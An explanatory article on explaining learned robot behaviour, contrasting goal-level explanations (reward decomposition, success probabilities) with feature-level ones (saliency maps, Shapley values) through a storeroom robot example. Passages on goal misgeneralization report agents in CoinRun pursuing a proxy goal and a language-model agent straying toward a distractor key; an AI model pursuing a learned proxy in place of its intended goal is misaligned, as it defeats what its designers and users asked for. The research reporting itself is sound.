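# Combining goal-level and feature-level explanations of learned robot behaviour

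## What are goal-level and feature-level explanations?

Goal-level and feature-level explanations are two ways to explain the actions of a robot that learned its behaviour from experience. A goal-level explanation describes the goals, subgoals or expected rewards that an action serves. A feature-level explanation identifies the inputs or internal quantities that influenced the action. Researchers usually produce the two with different techniques, and for a long time they published this work in separate literatures.

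A small wheeled robot in a storeroom has to visit two shelves, one at the west end and one at the east end, in either order, while keeping clear of a crate on the floor between them. After visiting the east shelf, it returns to the middle of the room and turns south instead of continuing west. A person watching asks why. One answer is that the robot is on its way to the west shelf and the crate is too close to the direct route. Another is that the reading from the distance sensor on the robot's left side had the most influence on its choice.

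Both answers can be true of the same turn, but they have different uses. The bystander can use the first to guess that the robot will soon swing back west. An engineer can use the second to work out where to look if the turn was a mistake, since a dirty sensor on the left could have caused it even with no crate there.

### How the robot came to turn south

The robot learned by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its *policy* is the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each situation. In many current systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs an action. The *reward function* is the score that training maximises. A designer writes it, and here it might give 10 points for reaching the left shelf, deduct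 1 for every step, and deduct a further 5 for any step ending right beside the crate.

The turn south loses a point and makes sense only because of what comes later. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, argues that the field needs its own explanation methods for this reason. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, feedback follows each answer immediately. A reinforcement learner has to account for both short-term and long-term consequences, which explanation methods built for supervised learning do not capture.

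The *Q-value* of an action puts a number on those consequences. It is the total future reward to expect if the robot takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and so on. E is the average over the possible random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the left shelf is three steps due west. The direct route takes three steps, the first of which ends beside the crate, so the rewards are −6, −1 and 9 (the prize of 10 minus the penalty of 1 for the last step). That gives west a Q-value of −6 − 0.9 + 7.29 = 0.39. The detour takes five steps, with rewards of −1 four times and then 9, which gives south a Q-value of about 2.47. Without the crate, west would have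 a Q-value of 5.39 and the robot would have gone straight on.

An explanation of this one turn is *local*, while an explanation of the robot's behaviour as a whole is *global*. Either kind can be about goals or features. For example, "it goes to the nearer shelf first" is a global, goal-level explanation, and a ranking of the sensors by their average influence on ten thousand decisions is a global, feature-level one.

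### Features outside and inside the network

The features in a feature-level explanation can be input features or internal factors. *Input features* are what the policy receives, such as distance readings, the robot's own coordinates, and a pair of flags that record which shelves it has visited. A saliency map marks the input features that most affect the output. *Internal factors* are quantities that the network computes between input and action, such as a direction in its activations (the numbers that its artificial neurons output).

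For instance, the storeroom robot's network might contain a direction along which activity rises whenever the crate is between the robot and a shelf it has not yet visited. No single sensor measures this, so a ranking of the sensors could not show it. An engineer who found such a factor would first have to work out what it represents, whereas the meaning of the left distance reading is already known.

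### Three things that people call the robot's goal

"Goal" is the more ambiguous term. It can mean the reward that shaped the robot's training, a target the robot was given or set for itself, or a purpose an observer ascribes to it. These are easy to confuse because all three may coincide for a single turn in the storeroom.

In reinforcement learning the usual answer is the reward. Behind it stands Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of goals for the claim to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over such histories. They prove that a reward function which looks only at the latest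 step can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard ones of expected utility theory:

- The preferences rank every pair of options, with ties allowed.
- They do not run in circles.
- They stay the same when one mixes an equal chance of some third outcome into both options.
- Between a better and a worse outcome there is always a gamble exactly as good as any outcome in the middle.

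The fifth axiom is their own and concerns time. Adding the same step to the front of two histories may change the strength of the preference between them only by multiplying it by a factor from 0 to 1, which is the discount for that step.

Ordinary wishes can fail to meet these conditions. A storeroom manager who has no view on how many minutes of delay would make up for one scrape against a colleague has not ranked every pair. A designer who writes a reward function anyway has made that choice for the manager. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own goals from those of a designer, who may observe things that the agent cannot. The storeroom robot's reward function records the designer's goals, as far as the designer managed to write them down.

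A robot may learn to pursue a goal other than the intended one. *CoinRun* is a simulated platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), some agents were trained only on levels with the coin at the end. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, these agents could miss it and still run competently to the end. The error became rarer as the coin's position in training became more varied. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the *proxy goal* behind such errors as a reward function that would lead to much the same best behaviour as the true one in most training situations, but to radically different behaviour in some new ones. In that paper's experiments, the error became less common, but did not disappear, when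 training minimised the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score instead of maximising its average score.

The storeroom robot could go wrong in the same way. If the left shelf stood against the west wall throughout training, driving to the shelf and driving to the wall would have earned the same points. Someone who explained the turn by copying out the reward function would say the robot was heading for the shelf. If it had learned to head for the wall instead, nobody would find out until the shelf was moved.

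Engineers also use "goal" for a target that the policy receives as an input. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives the standard form, a policy π(a | g, s) that chooses action a from the state s and a goal g. The target may come from a person who types in coordinates, or from a higher-level policy in the same robot that gives a subgoal to a lower-level policy. The higher-level policy then scores the lower-level one by −‖φ(s′) − g‖², the negative squared distance between the subgoal and φ(s′), a condensed description of the state the robot has just reached. For the turn south, g might be a point on the floor a metre below the crate.

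A goal of this sort is stored in the robot's memory, so a program can print it at any moment. Whether people can understand it depends on φ. If φ keeps only the robot's position, g is a place on the map, but if φ is a compression learned by a network, g may be a row of numbers with no obvious meaning. Storing a goal also doesn't guarantee that the lower-level policy is good at reaching it. Because the policy receives g alongside the sensor readings, g is also an input feature and can appear in either kind of explanation.

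An observer can also read a goal into the robot's movements. MacDermott and colleagues turned this into a measure. They count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In their example, a mouse walks through a maze to a piece of cheese. It may be after that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and the walk is consistent with all three. In their view, a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system well, and a different model might fit too.

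Their case rests on thought experiments and on how difficult the calculations become once several agents interact. It seems to be a stronger case against exact measurement than against ascribing goals at all. Moving the shelf would distinguish a robot that seeks the shelf from one that seeks the west wall, much as moving the coin did in *CoinRun*, though many finer alternatives would still fit the result.

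An agent's apparent goal can differ from its target even when the target is stated in plain words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the language model GPT-OSS-20B in control of an agent in a simulated grid world and told it to reach a goal square. One layout contained a key but no door. The agent reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but 75% of the moves that strayed from a best path went towards the key, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Someone who watched only those runs might well conclude that the agent was after the key. Arghal, Chen and colleagues treat the key as a distractor, and hold that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably.

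### Where the division comes from

The distinction between the two kinds of explanation grew out of a distinction between two research fields, which *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) calls data-driven and goal-driven explainable AI. Data-driven work tries to understand an opaque machine-learning system's decision from the data that went into it, for example by finding the input features responsible for an output. Goal-driven work aims to build agents and robots that can explain their behaviour to a lay user. The paper stresses the lay user because people readily credit robots with beliefs and intentions. If nobody explains what a robot is doing, its user makes up an explanation that may not match anything in the machine.

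These definitions use different criteria, since the data-driven one specifies a type of machine and the goal-driven one a type of audience. The storeroom robot belongs to both fields because it runs on an opaque network and works among people who want to know where it is going. For learned robots, it is clearer to apply the distinction to explanations than to the systems they explain.

The goal-driven field then rarely dealt with learned behaviour. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from the decade up to 2018. Nine generated explanations from a belief-desire-intention design, in which a program stores its beliefs and aims explicitly. Three used neural networks, and 22 did not make their method clear. About a third reported no evaluation.

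A later review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023), *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, takes up the same contrast in autonomous systems that pursue "given or self-generated goals". It sorts these systems by how they act. Deliberative agents plan with a model of the world. Reactive agents respond to the present situation without such a model, and the review puts most learned policies in this group. Hybrid agents do both. Sado and colleagues found that explanations of deliberative agents covered plans and beliefs but were not grounded in sensor data, while explanations of reactive agents covered sensor data but little or none of the agents' reasoning.

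Their section on hybrid methods describes only one framework, PeCoX, by Neerincx and colleagues. One part of it explains perception by giving a confidence estimate and the reasons the system chose one classification over another. The other part explains actions by goals, beliefs and simulated emotions.

### Why planners could report their goals

If the storeroom robot ran on a belief-desire-intention program instead of a trained network, its memory would hold separate entries for the belief that the crate is at a certain spot, the desire to visit the left shelf, and the intention to go round by the south. The program would turn the robot because of those entries. Sado and colleagues describe a design by Harbers and colleagues that logs all the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects the entries relevant to the action. WHY-Plan, Korpan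 and Epstein's method for robot navigation planners, answers a question about a route by comparing the robot's objective, such as avoiding crowds, with one the questioner may have had in mind, such as taking the shortest path.

Logged explanations are probably *faithful*, meaning that they match what actually produced the behaviour, because they repeat the entries that the program used. However, somebody has to write the underlying knowledge by hand, and many of the methods in the review work only in the setting they were built for. A faithful explanation can also be factually wrong. If the crate has moved and the robot has not updated its belief, it will cite a crate that is no longer there.

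Training leaves no such entries. The reward function stays in the designer's code, and only its effect on the network's weights reaches the robot. Sado and colleagues write that by the end of training an agent may value one action above another, while the reasons for the difference have been lost. At the turn south, the Q-values were 2.47 for south and 0.39 for west. We can't tell from these two numbers that the crate took five points off the western route, because a longer road or a smaller prize could have produced the same figures. Many trained policies do not even hold Q-values, only a mapping from readings to actions.

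Researchers can restore some of this information. Reward decomposition means learning a separate Q-value for each meaningful part of the reward. It would show the crate's five points separately if the designer had made the crate its own part of the reward. Cruz and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, gave agents in simulated grid worlds a memory of the situations and actions in each past episode. An agent could use this memory to work out how likely each action was to lead to success and how many steps success would take, and could give those figures as its reason for acting. The memory grows with the number of possible situations, so the method is limited to fairly small problems.

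## How is each kind produced from a learned policy?

Researchers produce goal-level explanations of a learned policy by calculating what an action leads to, such as the reward of each type or the chance of finishing the task. They produce feature-level explanations by hiding parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes.

### Reward decomposition

The storeroom robot's two Q-values hide the effect of the crate because each is a single total. Reward decomposition keeps the rewards apart. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the designer name a set of reward components, and at every step the training program passes on the reward for each one separately. The ordinary reward is their sum:

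R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

A Q-value is an average of discounted sums of rewards, and sums and averages can be taken one component at a time. So the Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c(s, a) is the future reward of type c alone, if the robot takes action a now and then follows its policy. The storeroom robot's reward has three components: the prize for the shelf, the charge for each step, and the penalty for being beside the crate. With the rewards and discount factor from before, the two actions come out like this:

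| Component | West | South | South minus west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 8.1 | 6.6 | −1.5 |
| Steps | −2.7 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Crate | −5.0 | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| Total | 0.4 | 2.5 | +2.1 |

The detour brings the prize later and takes two more steps. Avoiding the crate is worth more than both of those losses together.

The robot has to learn these component values, and the way it learns them matters a good deal. After each step, the program knows the situation s, the action a, the reward r_c for each component and the next situation s′. It first works out which action the whole robot would take next:

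a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Then it moves every component towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of that same next action:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move.

An older method, HRA, updates each component using whichever next action is best for that component alone. In the storeroom, this would calculate the shelf component as if the robot drove straight past the crate, and the crate component as if it stayed well away. The robot can't do both on the same trip, so the components add up to more reward than any policy could collect.

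Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this affects behaviour in Cliffworld, a small simulated grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures. Taking a treasure ends the episode. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and stayed there until time ran out. For every action except taking the treasure, the gold component was high, because an agent still in play could in principle go back for the gold among the cliffs. The treasure component stayed about as high as before, since the treasure would still be there afterwards. Taking the treasure was the correct move, but it was also the only one that gave up the predicted gold, which the agent never went back to collect.

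Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already reported this problem for agents whose subagents each have their own Q-values. The whole agent behaved suboptimally when every subagent learned selfishly, but it reached the best policy when they all used Sarsa, a learning rule that updates Q-values using the action the agent actually takes next.

Sarsa has a drawback for explanation, though, because its values include the consequences of the random actions an agent takes to explore during training. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used Sarsa to train an agent with six reward components to play a simple strategy game. The components for damage to friendly units were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless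 it had no other option. The values still reflected random moves, so anyone who read them as an account of the finished agent would have thought it strangely fearful of damage to friendly units.

Updating with a⁺ avoids this problem because a⁺ is always the action the robot would choose without exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each Q_c then converges to its correct value under the best policy if the program stores the values in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof does not cover neural networks. In Cliffworld, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the neural network version of their method and a Sarsa version both ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large.

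### Explaining one choice by its rewards

A *reward difference explanation* compares two actions component by component:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

The last column of the table above is a difference explanation, which designers usually draw as a bar chart. In a smaller example, a robot's score has just two components, a penalty for the remaining distance to its target and a penalty for coming close to an obstacle. East scores −20 for the target and −9 for the obstacle, a total of −29. South scores −22 and −3, a total of −25, so the robot goes south by a margin of 4. The difference explanation, south minus east, is −2 for the target and +6 for the obstacle, which means south is slightly worse for reaching the target and much better for keeping clear of the obstacle.

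Real rewards can have many more parts. The reward function for the video game Dota 2 that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention has over ten, and a person may not want to read ten bars for every turn. Their *minimal sufficient explanation* picks out the few that are enough to decide the choice. The explanation has a positive part and a negative part.

The positive part lists the components that favour the chosen action, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total favouring the rejected action. Here the target favours the rejected action by 2 points and the obstacle favours going south by 6, so the obstacle term alone justifies going south. If a battery component had also favoured south by 1 point, the explanation would leave it out.

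The negative part shows why every reason in the positive part was necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the positive reasons left after the smallest one is removed. Here there is only one positive reason, so nothing is left, and the target's 2-point disadvantage is enough. The complete explanation is therefore "south because of the obstacle, although it is a little worse for the target". When the chosen action is better on every component, both parts are empty.

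These explanations can reveal an unwelcome dependence on shaping rewards, the extra points that a designer adds to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the explanations to Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing with eight reward components, four of which were shaping rewards. Close to the landing pad, the minimal explanation for which engine to fire consisted of the shaping rewards for velocity and for distance to the pad, rather than the crash penalty one would expect. The same was generally true at other points in the landing, so although the rocket landed safely, its choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards.

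The agents in these examples all choose actions by comparing Q-values. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extend the idea to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the system chooses the action and another estimates its value. They use the component values to find out why training has gone wrong.

This only works if the reward divides into parts that mean something to people. If a robot earns only a single point for finishing its job, its reward has one component, and a chart with one bar shows no trade-off. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a way to learn the components when nobody has supplied them. The method looks for components where pursuing one does not also earn the reward from the others. The learned components have no names, so someone would still have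 to find out what earns each one.

Even a hand-written division depends on the designer's taste. If the storeroom's designer had combined the step charge and the crate penalty as "travel costs", the robot would have behaved the same way, but its explanation for turning south would have been +3.6 for travel costs, with no mention of a crate.

### Chances of success

Reward points are also hard to interpret for people who did not write the reward function. They learn little from a Q-value of −0.181 for turning left, but can understand a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) make this comparison in *Explainable robotic systems*. They kept the episode memory from their earlier grid-world work and added two less resource-intensive ways to estimate the chance of success.

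The *memory-based* method estimates an action's probability of success from records of past episodes. It divides the number of times the robot took the action in a successful episode by the total number of times it took the action. If the robot has left the first room by the left door 40 times, and 30 of those trips ended at the goal, the estimate is 75%.

The *learning-based* method replaces the records with a second table, which the robot learns alongside its Q-values:

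P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The flag φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The formula has no discount factor, so a success far in the future counts as much as one in the next step. Unlike the episode memory, the table does not grow.

The *introspection-based* method stores nothing extra and converts the Q-value directly. If the only reward is a prize R that comes n steps from now, then Q is roughly R × γⁿ, so the ratio of Q to R indicates how far away the prize is. The method turns that ratio into a percentage:

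P = (1 − σ) × [½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1]

Any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. The experimenters supply σ, the level of randomness in the robot's movements. They chose the shape of the curve to fit the behaviour of the other two methods.

Cruz and colleagues tried the methods on three tasks in a robot simulator. In the first, a mobile robot started in one of six connected rooms and had to reach a table in the last. It could take either of two equally long routes, and each of the four rooms in between had an exit that ended the attempt in failure. The second task was the same, except that 10% of the robot's movements were subject to chance. In the third, a robot arm sorted six objects onto two tables using only camera images.

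After 50 practice episodes in the first task, the memory-based method estimated the robot's chance of success at 48% if it went left from the start, 70% if it went right and 64% if it stayed put for a moment. By the end of training, all three estimates were close to 90%. The researchers used the memory-based estimates as a benchmark for the other methods, and a noisy copy of them as a control. The introspection-based method came closest to the benchmark in both navigation tasks, with mean squared errors below 0.01. The learning-based method's errors were between 0.011 and 0.018. For one action in the task with chance movements, its error was slightly larger than the noisy copy's, although its estimates rose and fell with the benchmark during training.

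The sorting-arm experiment used only the introspection-based method, because camera images make a table of situations impossible. The method estimated a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. The task had no benchmark, so the accuracy of these estimates is unknown.

The formula can mislead because it treats anything that lowers a Q-value as a risk of failure. The storeroom robot is certain to reach the shelf by either route. With a prize of 10, the formula turns its Q-value of 0.39 for west into a 30% chance of success and its 2.47 for south into 70%. The bystander would conclude that the robot usually fails when it goes west, but it only receives a penalty for passing the crate. Distance also lowers the estimate, even without penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula would give a robot that never fails a 54% chance of success at 20 steps from its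 prize and zero at 44 steps. The navigation task in the experiment was short and had rewards only at the end, so it suited this method.

Cruz and colleagues also rebuilt the rooms for a physical robot and showed a user an explanation as either a Q-value or a percentage. They present this as a proof of concept and draw no conclusion from it about what people understand.

### Perturbation saliency

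On the feature side, the simplest technique needs only a policy that one can run again on an altered input. For the storeroom robot, an engineer could replace the left distance reading with a typical value, run the network again, and see how far its preference for south falls. Doing the same for every reading in turn gives a ranking of the sensors. For images the result is a saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen:

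1. Run the network on the current frame and record its scores for the possible actions.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame around one point and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the network on the altered frame and record the scores again.
4. Square the change in each score, add up the squares, and halve the total. This is the saliency of that point.
5. Repeat for points across the whole frame, five pixels apart, and colour the frame by the results.

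In symbols, the saliency of the point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with the blur, and π stands for the network's raw action scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The researchers blur the patch because covering it with a grey square would add edges and a colour that were not there before, and the network might react to those. Their networks also estimate the value of the current situation, so they make a second map from the change in that estimate.

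The maps changed how the researchers understood one of their agents, which played Pong, a simple tennis game. It won over 95% of the time with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But as the ball approached, the map was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost dark everywhere else, including around the ball. The opponent in this version of the game is completely predictable. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of movements that works against this one opponent.

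The meaning of a bright patch is less clear when an agent outputs Q-values. Suppose blurring a patch lowers the Q-values of two actions from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2. The patch gets a high score, yet the agent makes the same choice by the same margin. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, therefore measured the two effects separately. They compared five ways of making saliency maps, using a thousand frames from each of four Atari games. Starting from a completely obscured frame, they uncovered the pixels in the order the map ranked them. They recorded how quickly the Q-value of the agent's original choice recovered, and how quickly that choice regained its advantage over the situation's general value. A technique could do well on one measure and much less well on the other. So an engineer who wants to know why the robot turned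 has to look at the difference between actions, since a map of overall value may only show what makes the situation good or bad.

### Testing what people conclude from the maps

Even a saliency map that correctly marks the important pixels explains nothing until someone interprets it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers in 11 papers had based on saliency maps. In 40 of them, the researchers went beyond naming the bright areas and offered an account of what the agent had learned. Only three had any further experimental evidence.

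Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. Each had the form "this object is salient, so the agent has learned to represent X, which explains its behaviour". Blurring pixels can't test such a claim because a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any possible game state. They instead used versions of the games that let an experimenter change the state, for example by moving an object, and then display the new state as a normal screen. If the claim is right, the saliency should follow the object.

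The best-known claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball up through it, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim by moving the brick pattern sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The agent may have learned something about a tunnel in one place, but the evidence was against a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

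The other two claims were about Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The score display was often as salient as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The experimenters reset the score to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's results to different degrees, mostly because it died early, yet the score stayed about as salient as before. The display evidently affected play, but nobody could have told from the saliency map alone which change would do the most damage.

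The remaining claim was that enemies become more salient as they come closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over a thousand frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between the five enemies' distance from the agent and their saliency. Moving enemies nearer or further away had close to zero effect on their saliency.

So none of the three claims held up. Three claims about two games are a small sample, and Atrey and colleagues picked behaviour that was popular or unusual, which may not be typical. Still, all three had looked reasonable to people watching the maps. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. This can be quite easy with a robot. If its map is bright around the crate, one can move the crate and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

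### Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If two of the storeroom robot's sensors can detect the crate, hiding either one changes nothing because the other still detects it, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values deal with this by hiding features in every possible combination.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, where a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties together can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even the small party that looks unimportant.

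To apply this to a robot, let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every set C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in it. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. One can think of revealing the features one by one, noting how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averaging that change over all orders.

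Two features can be revealed in only two orders. Suppose the output is the probability that the robot turns south, and the features are the left distance reading and the flag that records whether the robot has visited the east shelf. The probability is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.6 with only the distance reading, 0.3 with only the flag, and 0.9 with both.

- Distance reading: it adds 0.4 when it comes first (0.6 − 0.2) and 0.6 when it comes second (0.9 − 0.3). The average is 0.5.
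- Flag: it adds 0.1 when it comes first (0.3 − 0.2) and 0.3 when it comes second (0.9 − 0.6). The average is 0.2.

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the output when both features are known and the output when neither is. Hiding one feature at a time would have given 0.6 and 0.3, and their total of 0.9 is too high. The Shapley value is the only way of sharing the credit that satisfies four axioms. One is that the values add up to this difference. The others are that features with identical effects get equal values, that a feature with no effect gets zero, and that when two outputs are combined, the values combine in the same proportions.

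The formula doesn't specify how to treat an unknown feature, but a network needs a number for every input. The popular software package SHAP fills in the missing numbers as if the features were independent, which a robot's features rarely are. For example, it might keep the robot's real position beside the west wall but fill in a left distance reading from the middle of the room, giving the network a situation that cannot occur. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, instead average over the situations that the agent encounters and that match the known features, weighting each by how often it occurs.

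### Action, value or performance

Beechey and colleagues call their approach SVERL. Their main complaint about earlier work is that it did not make clear what the Shapley values were values of. A feature can contribute to three things:

- The *action*: how much the feature changes the probability that the agent chooses a particular action.
- The *value*: how much it changes a prediction of future reward, on the assumption that the agent goes on acting with all its features available.
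- The *performance*: how much it changes the reward the agent can really expect, given that without the feature it might act differently.

The 2025 paper calls these behaviour, prediction and outcome. In one example, an agent navigating a city reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. Its policy is to turn left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. The sign contributes a lot to the action but nothing to performance, since the agent would have arrived just as soon without it.

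A feature can also affect the predicted reward without affecting performance. Beechey and colleagues show this in a simulated grid of two rows and two columns, where the best action is always north. The agent can expect a total reward of 8 from either cell in the bottom row and 9 from either cell in the top row. Its features are its x and y coordinates, and it is in the bottom left cell. Without y, the predicted reward is the average, 8.5, whether or not the agent has x. Adding y lowers the prediction to 8 in both cases, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the prediction. But the agent would go north whichever coordinates it had, so y doesn't change how well it does and has a Shapley value of zero for performance.

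To calculate a feature's contribution to performance, the method removes features from the agent in one situation only. In that situation, the agent acts on the average of what it would do in all situations that match the remaining features. Everywhere else, it follows its usual policy. The value v(C) is the total reward it can then expect.

They calculated these contributions exactly for several simulated games, and some were negative. In a taxi game, knowing the passenger's destination made the agent do worse before it picked the passenger up. When the agent didn't know the passenger's location, knowing the destination made it more likely to head for the wrong place. In a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 possible situations, one square contributed far more than any other. It was the only square that revealed the exact position of the second mine.

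Even with a precise definition, the numbers measure only how much a feature contributed. Beechey and colleagues say of their method, as Atrey and colleagues say of saliency maps, that any explanation of why a feature mattered is a new hypothesis and should be tested.

### Making Shapley values affordable

Exact Shapley values soon require too much computation, because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. With 36 features, there are almost 69 billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present FastSVERL, a faster method that trains neural networks to estimate the values.

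The method uses two networks to explain actions. The first receives situations with some features blanked out at random and learns to predict the probability that the policy, which receives every feature, gives to an action. Because this network can't recover the hidden features, its error is smallest when it predicts the average probability over all situations that match the visible features. This average is v(C), where C is the set of visible features. The second network outputs a number for each feature. Training makes the numbers for any set of features C add up as nearly as possible to v(C) − v(no features), and a final correction shares any remaining difference equally among the features. After training, explaining a new situation takes a single run of the second network.

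The same scheme works for value, but performance requires another network, which learns how much reward the agent would collect if it lost some of its features in the situation being explained.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 possible situations, the researchers could compare the estimates with exact values. The mean squared errors were below 0.01 for performance, the hardest of the three. Errors were larger when one network learned from another's estimates than when it learned from exact values. In a larger version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion situations, training stabilised after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second. Nobody could calculate the exact values for this version. As Beechey and Şimşek point out, the second network's low error shows only that it had learned to match the first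 network's estimates, which might be wrong.

They also tried to keep the explanations up to date while an agent was still learning. When its policy changed quickly, the explanations fell behind and their errors rose sharply, unless the explaining networks received at least ten updates for every policy update. This matters for a robot that keeps learning after deployment. The original method uses an average from the first of its networks, but a variant with only one network uses a single matching situation drawn at random instead. This variant halved total training time and was more accurate in the small version of Mastermind.

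All of these experiments used simulated games and grids with a limited set of actions. Physical robots usually have continuous sensor readings, which make it harder to average over matching situations. Computing the average requires knowing how often the robot encounters each situation, and with continuous readings the robot may never encounter exactly the same one twice. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another network to estimate those frequencies.

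## How do the two kinds relate?

Goal-level and feature-level explanations usually answer different questions about the same action, so both can be right. But they depend on each other. A sensor reading influences a robot's choice by changing its estimate of the situation, and that estimate matters only because the robot's goals make some outcomes better than others. If the robot uses reward decomposition, a single table can show both kinds of explanation, with a row for each feature and a column for each reward component.

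### Stances and levels

A person playing chess against a computer wants to predict its next move. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances:

- In the *physical stance*, the player works from the actual state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. A computer has far too many parts for this, so people mostly keep it for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.
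- In the *design stance*, the player works from the program, or from the job of each part, and assumes that everything functions properly.
- In the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the machine has certain information and certain goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it.

Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance. He also held that people can switch stances at will without contradicting themselves. For example, a chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance.

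In the storeroom, the bystander who expects the robot to swing back west takes the intentional stance, while the engineer who suspects a dirty sensor takes the physical stance. A ranking of the sensors doesn't quite fit any of the three stances. The design stance requires knowing what each part is for, and nobody assigned functions to the parts of a trained network. The ranking shows that the robot's choice depends on the left distance reading, but not what the network uses that reading for.

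The two kinds of explanation can still conflict, because taking the intentional stance means attributing information to the robot as well as goals. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. We expect it to go to the cheese because we assume that it has seen both, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. A mouse that had seen neither could go anywhere. Similarly, "it turned to avoid the crate" is correct only if the robot detected the crate. The explanation may sound sensible, but it is wrong if the readings that detect the crate had no effect on the robot's choice.

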